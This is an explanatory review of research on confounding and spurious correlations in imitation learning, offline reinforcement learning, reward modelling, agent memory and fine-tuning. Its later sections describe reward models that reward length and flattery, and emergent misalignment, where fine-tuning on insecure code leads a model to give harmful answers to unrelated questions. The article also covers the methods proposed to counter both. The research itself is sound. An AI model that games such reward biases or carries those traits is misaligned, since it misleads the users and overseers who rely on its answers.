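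Suppose the video has ten frames a second, the driver brakes for two seconds at a time, and the dashboard light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake whenever the light is on" will be wrong in only two frames per stop, one at the start and one at the end. Recognising every pedestrian and red traffic light is much harder, so a model trained by ERM may well learn to rely on the dashboard light. But when this model drives and a pedestrian steps out, the dashboard light is off, so the model does not brake and the light stays off. If the dashboard were covered during training, the model would have to learn to brake in response to what is on the road.

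Braking turns on the brake light. The light predicts what the driver does next because the same hazard keeps the driver braking from one frame to the next. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) therefore treats the hazard as a common cause of the braking and the light.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without a display of the previous action. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In use, those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations and also reduced the score.

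In one experiment in a realistic driving simulator, a model that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot, so the difference in distance is probably the better evidence.

As a remedy, the researchers first train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs. The demonstrations can't show which subset the expert used, so they let the network drive or play with different subsets and relate its total reward to the inputs it used. The network tends to get less reward when the subset includes the brake light. This is an intervention because the network now operates the brake, so the light no longer reflects the expert's decisions. For the car and the robot, tens of trial runs were enough to find the right inputs and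 recover most of the lost performance.

Another version queries the expert in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. For the car and the robot, it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert repeatedly corrects the learner. It did not work for the Atari games.

### Learning from logs alone

Offline reinforcement learning searches for a good policy using only a log of past actions and their results, which helps when trial runs can be dangerous or experts are not always available. Since the aim is often to do better than the people whose actions were logged, the method has to estimate the effect of each action, and hidden confounders can bias that estimate.

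*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road conditions that affect both braking and accidents but do not appear in the driving log. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the hazards occur on ice and half on dry roads. Drivers brake early for 80% of the hazards on ice and 20% of those on dry roads. Early braking halves the risk of an accident, from 10% to 5% on ice and from 1% to 0.5% on dry roads. In the log, 4.1% of the cases with early braking end in an accident, compared with 2.8% of the others, so an agent that learns from this log will avoid early braking.

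Medical records can cause the same bias. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors stop some treatments, and the record may omit the reason. An agent trained on these records might recommend stopping treatment for patients who could recover.

Liao and colleagues propose a method that combines several datasets, none of which is sufficient alone. One might contain an instrument and another proxies for the confounder. The analyst must specify which causal mechanisms are the same in the place where the agent will work. The method then estimates a range for the value of each policy and chooses the policy with the best worst case. If one policy is worth between 4 and 10 and another between 5 and 7, it chooses the second. For a single decision and a simple family of linear functions, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much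 data halves it.

This caution protects against errors from having too little data about an action, but not against errors from a false assumption about an instrument or a proxy. So far, the evidence that the method works comes from numerical experiments.

Shao considers imitation from logs when the expert saw some of the variables hidden from the agent but not others. The agent can infer part of what the expert saw from the history of events, and instrumental-variable methods deal with the noise that neither of them saw.

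### What a reward model learns from human preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward the model gives an answer and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward.

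If good answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. This does little harm as long as length and quality are correlated. But training the language model for high reward acts as an intervention on the answers, because the model can make them longer without making them better. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) cites evidence that reward models also respond to flattery and demographic features. Training on more comparisons may not solve the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned the wrong reward even from large numbers of comparisons.

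*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) models the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the person can confound this relationship, because people who rate answers often also write the prompts. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, which lead to more technical answers, and they also like technical answers more than other people do.

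Suppose 80% of experts but only 20% of other people prefer a technical answer to a plain one, and experts write 90% of the specialised prompts. In the data, people who write these prompts prefer the technical answer 74% of the time. If experts were 10% of all users and the developer assigned the prompts to users at random, the figure would be 26%. The 74% prediction is correct while the same mix of people asks these questions, but becomes wrong if more non-experts, such as patients, start asking them.

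Adjusting for expertise or assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, but an average preference could still hide that the two groups want different answers. Answers tailored to the average may suit neither group, or only the larger one.

The effects of different text features can also be impossible to separate. If every answer about work is formal and every other answer is informal, researchers can't tell from the data whether people like the tone or the topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting comparisons in which researchers deliberately vary particular features.

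*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes one way to create comparisons for training a reward model. A language model rewrites an answer to change one relevant quality, such as its accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewriting may also change the length or style, so the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. This trains the reward model to ignore differences such as length and style.

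*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. On mathematical problems, the average reward varied little with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. When the researchers added flattering phrases to the test answers, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar kinds. These tests cover only features the researchers already suspected, and a reward model may respond to others that nobody has checked.

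### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

Some language model agents store records of past tasks and retrieve them later. If an agent acts on a misleading pattern in those records, its actions may add more records of the same kind, much as a recommender system's output affects its own training data.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this in four settings: household tasks, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The researchers searched the records for pairs of events that occurred together although neither caused the other. In the household tasks, for example, visiting the fridge first had a 0.62 correlation with success. Agents that had to cool something went to the fridge and also tended to succeed, so the correlation fell to 0.03 among tasks of the same type.

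They then checked the pairs by editing the records. In the household and science simulators, they replayed tasks with the suspected common cause held fixed. In the conversations and shopping records, a language model rewrote the relevant passage. They counted an association as spurious if it disappeared when the common cause was fixed but remained when the cause could vary. When the cause was unrecorded, they fixed a recorded proxy instead, which makes those cases less certain. In total, 21,972 pairs passed the checks.

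The researchers planted these patterns in the agents' memories and asked questions to test whether the agents relied on them. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. The last two columns show how often the agent followed a misleading pattern.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
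| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 |

Some increase was inevitable, since an agent without a memory never saw the planted patterns. Some questions also call for a prediction, such as whether a task will succeed given that the agent visited the fridge first. An agent that doesn't know the type of task can reasonably base that prediction on an association. The errors are clearer in questions about what to do, such as whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral because successful agents often did.

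The proposed remedy, CAMEL, represents each record in the agent's memory as a list of numbers and subtracts the average for records written in the same situation, which removes what they share. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also ranks a record lower if its relevance seems to depend on the situation instead of its content.

In the household tasks, an agent using Llama 4 Maverick and the G-Memory system followed 57.6% of the patterns with an unrecorded common cause. CAMEL reduced this to 38.3%. It also reduced the figure for patterns with a recorded common cause from 41.9% to 22.9%, and raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%.

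### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at one task. Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this with a common cause. The dataset's creators asked for code from a malicious programmer who hides security flaws, which determined both the task, writing insecure code, and the writer's character. The two always occurred together in the data, so the model learned both.

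An experiment in the earlier research supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the harmful answers to other questions did not appear.

The remedy, GRASP, does not need anyone to label the unwanted trait. It works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the strongest single direction of change, uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1.
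3. Start again from the original model and repeat the fine-tuning, but remove that direction from every gradient g, replacing it with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The last formula subtracts the part of the update that points in the direction found in the second stage. The model keeps anything it had already learned in that direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it. This works if the unwanted trait changes the weights in one consistent direction while the task spreads its changes over many. If the task produced the strongest direction, GRASP would suppress part of the task instead.

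Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, asking it 800 general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of the answers counted as misaligned, or 4.0% with incoherent answers excluded. With GRASP, no answers counted as misaligned under either measure, and the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of the coding tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zero in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

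A second test involved training a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice. GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers to non-medical questions from 2.5% to 0.6%, without changing how closely the model followed the training data on medical questions.

These models, like those in the memory study, are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The results show that such errors can be large in the models tested, but don't measure how common the errors are in the strongest models. The researchers also chose datasets that seemed likely to meet the method's assumptions.

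The third test used Reddit posts about personal finance, selected so that 70% leaned to the political right and the rest were neutral. Before fine-tuning, the chat model had a 33.6% probability of giving a right-leaning answer to questions on other political topics, such as immigration. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this probability to 47.3%, but with GRASP it rose only to 39.7%.

GRASP also produced better financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning on these posts made the financial answers worse with either method.
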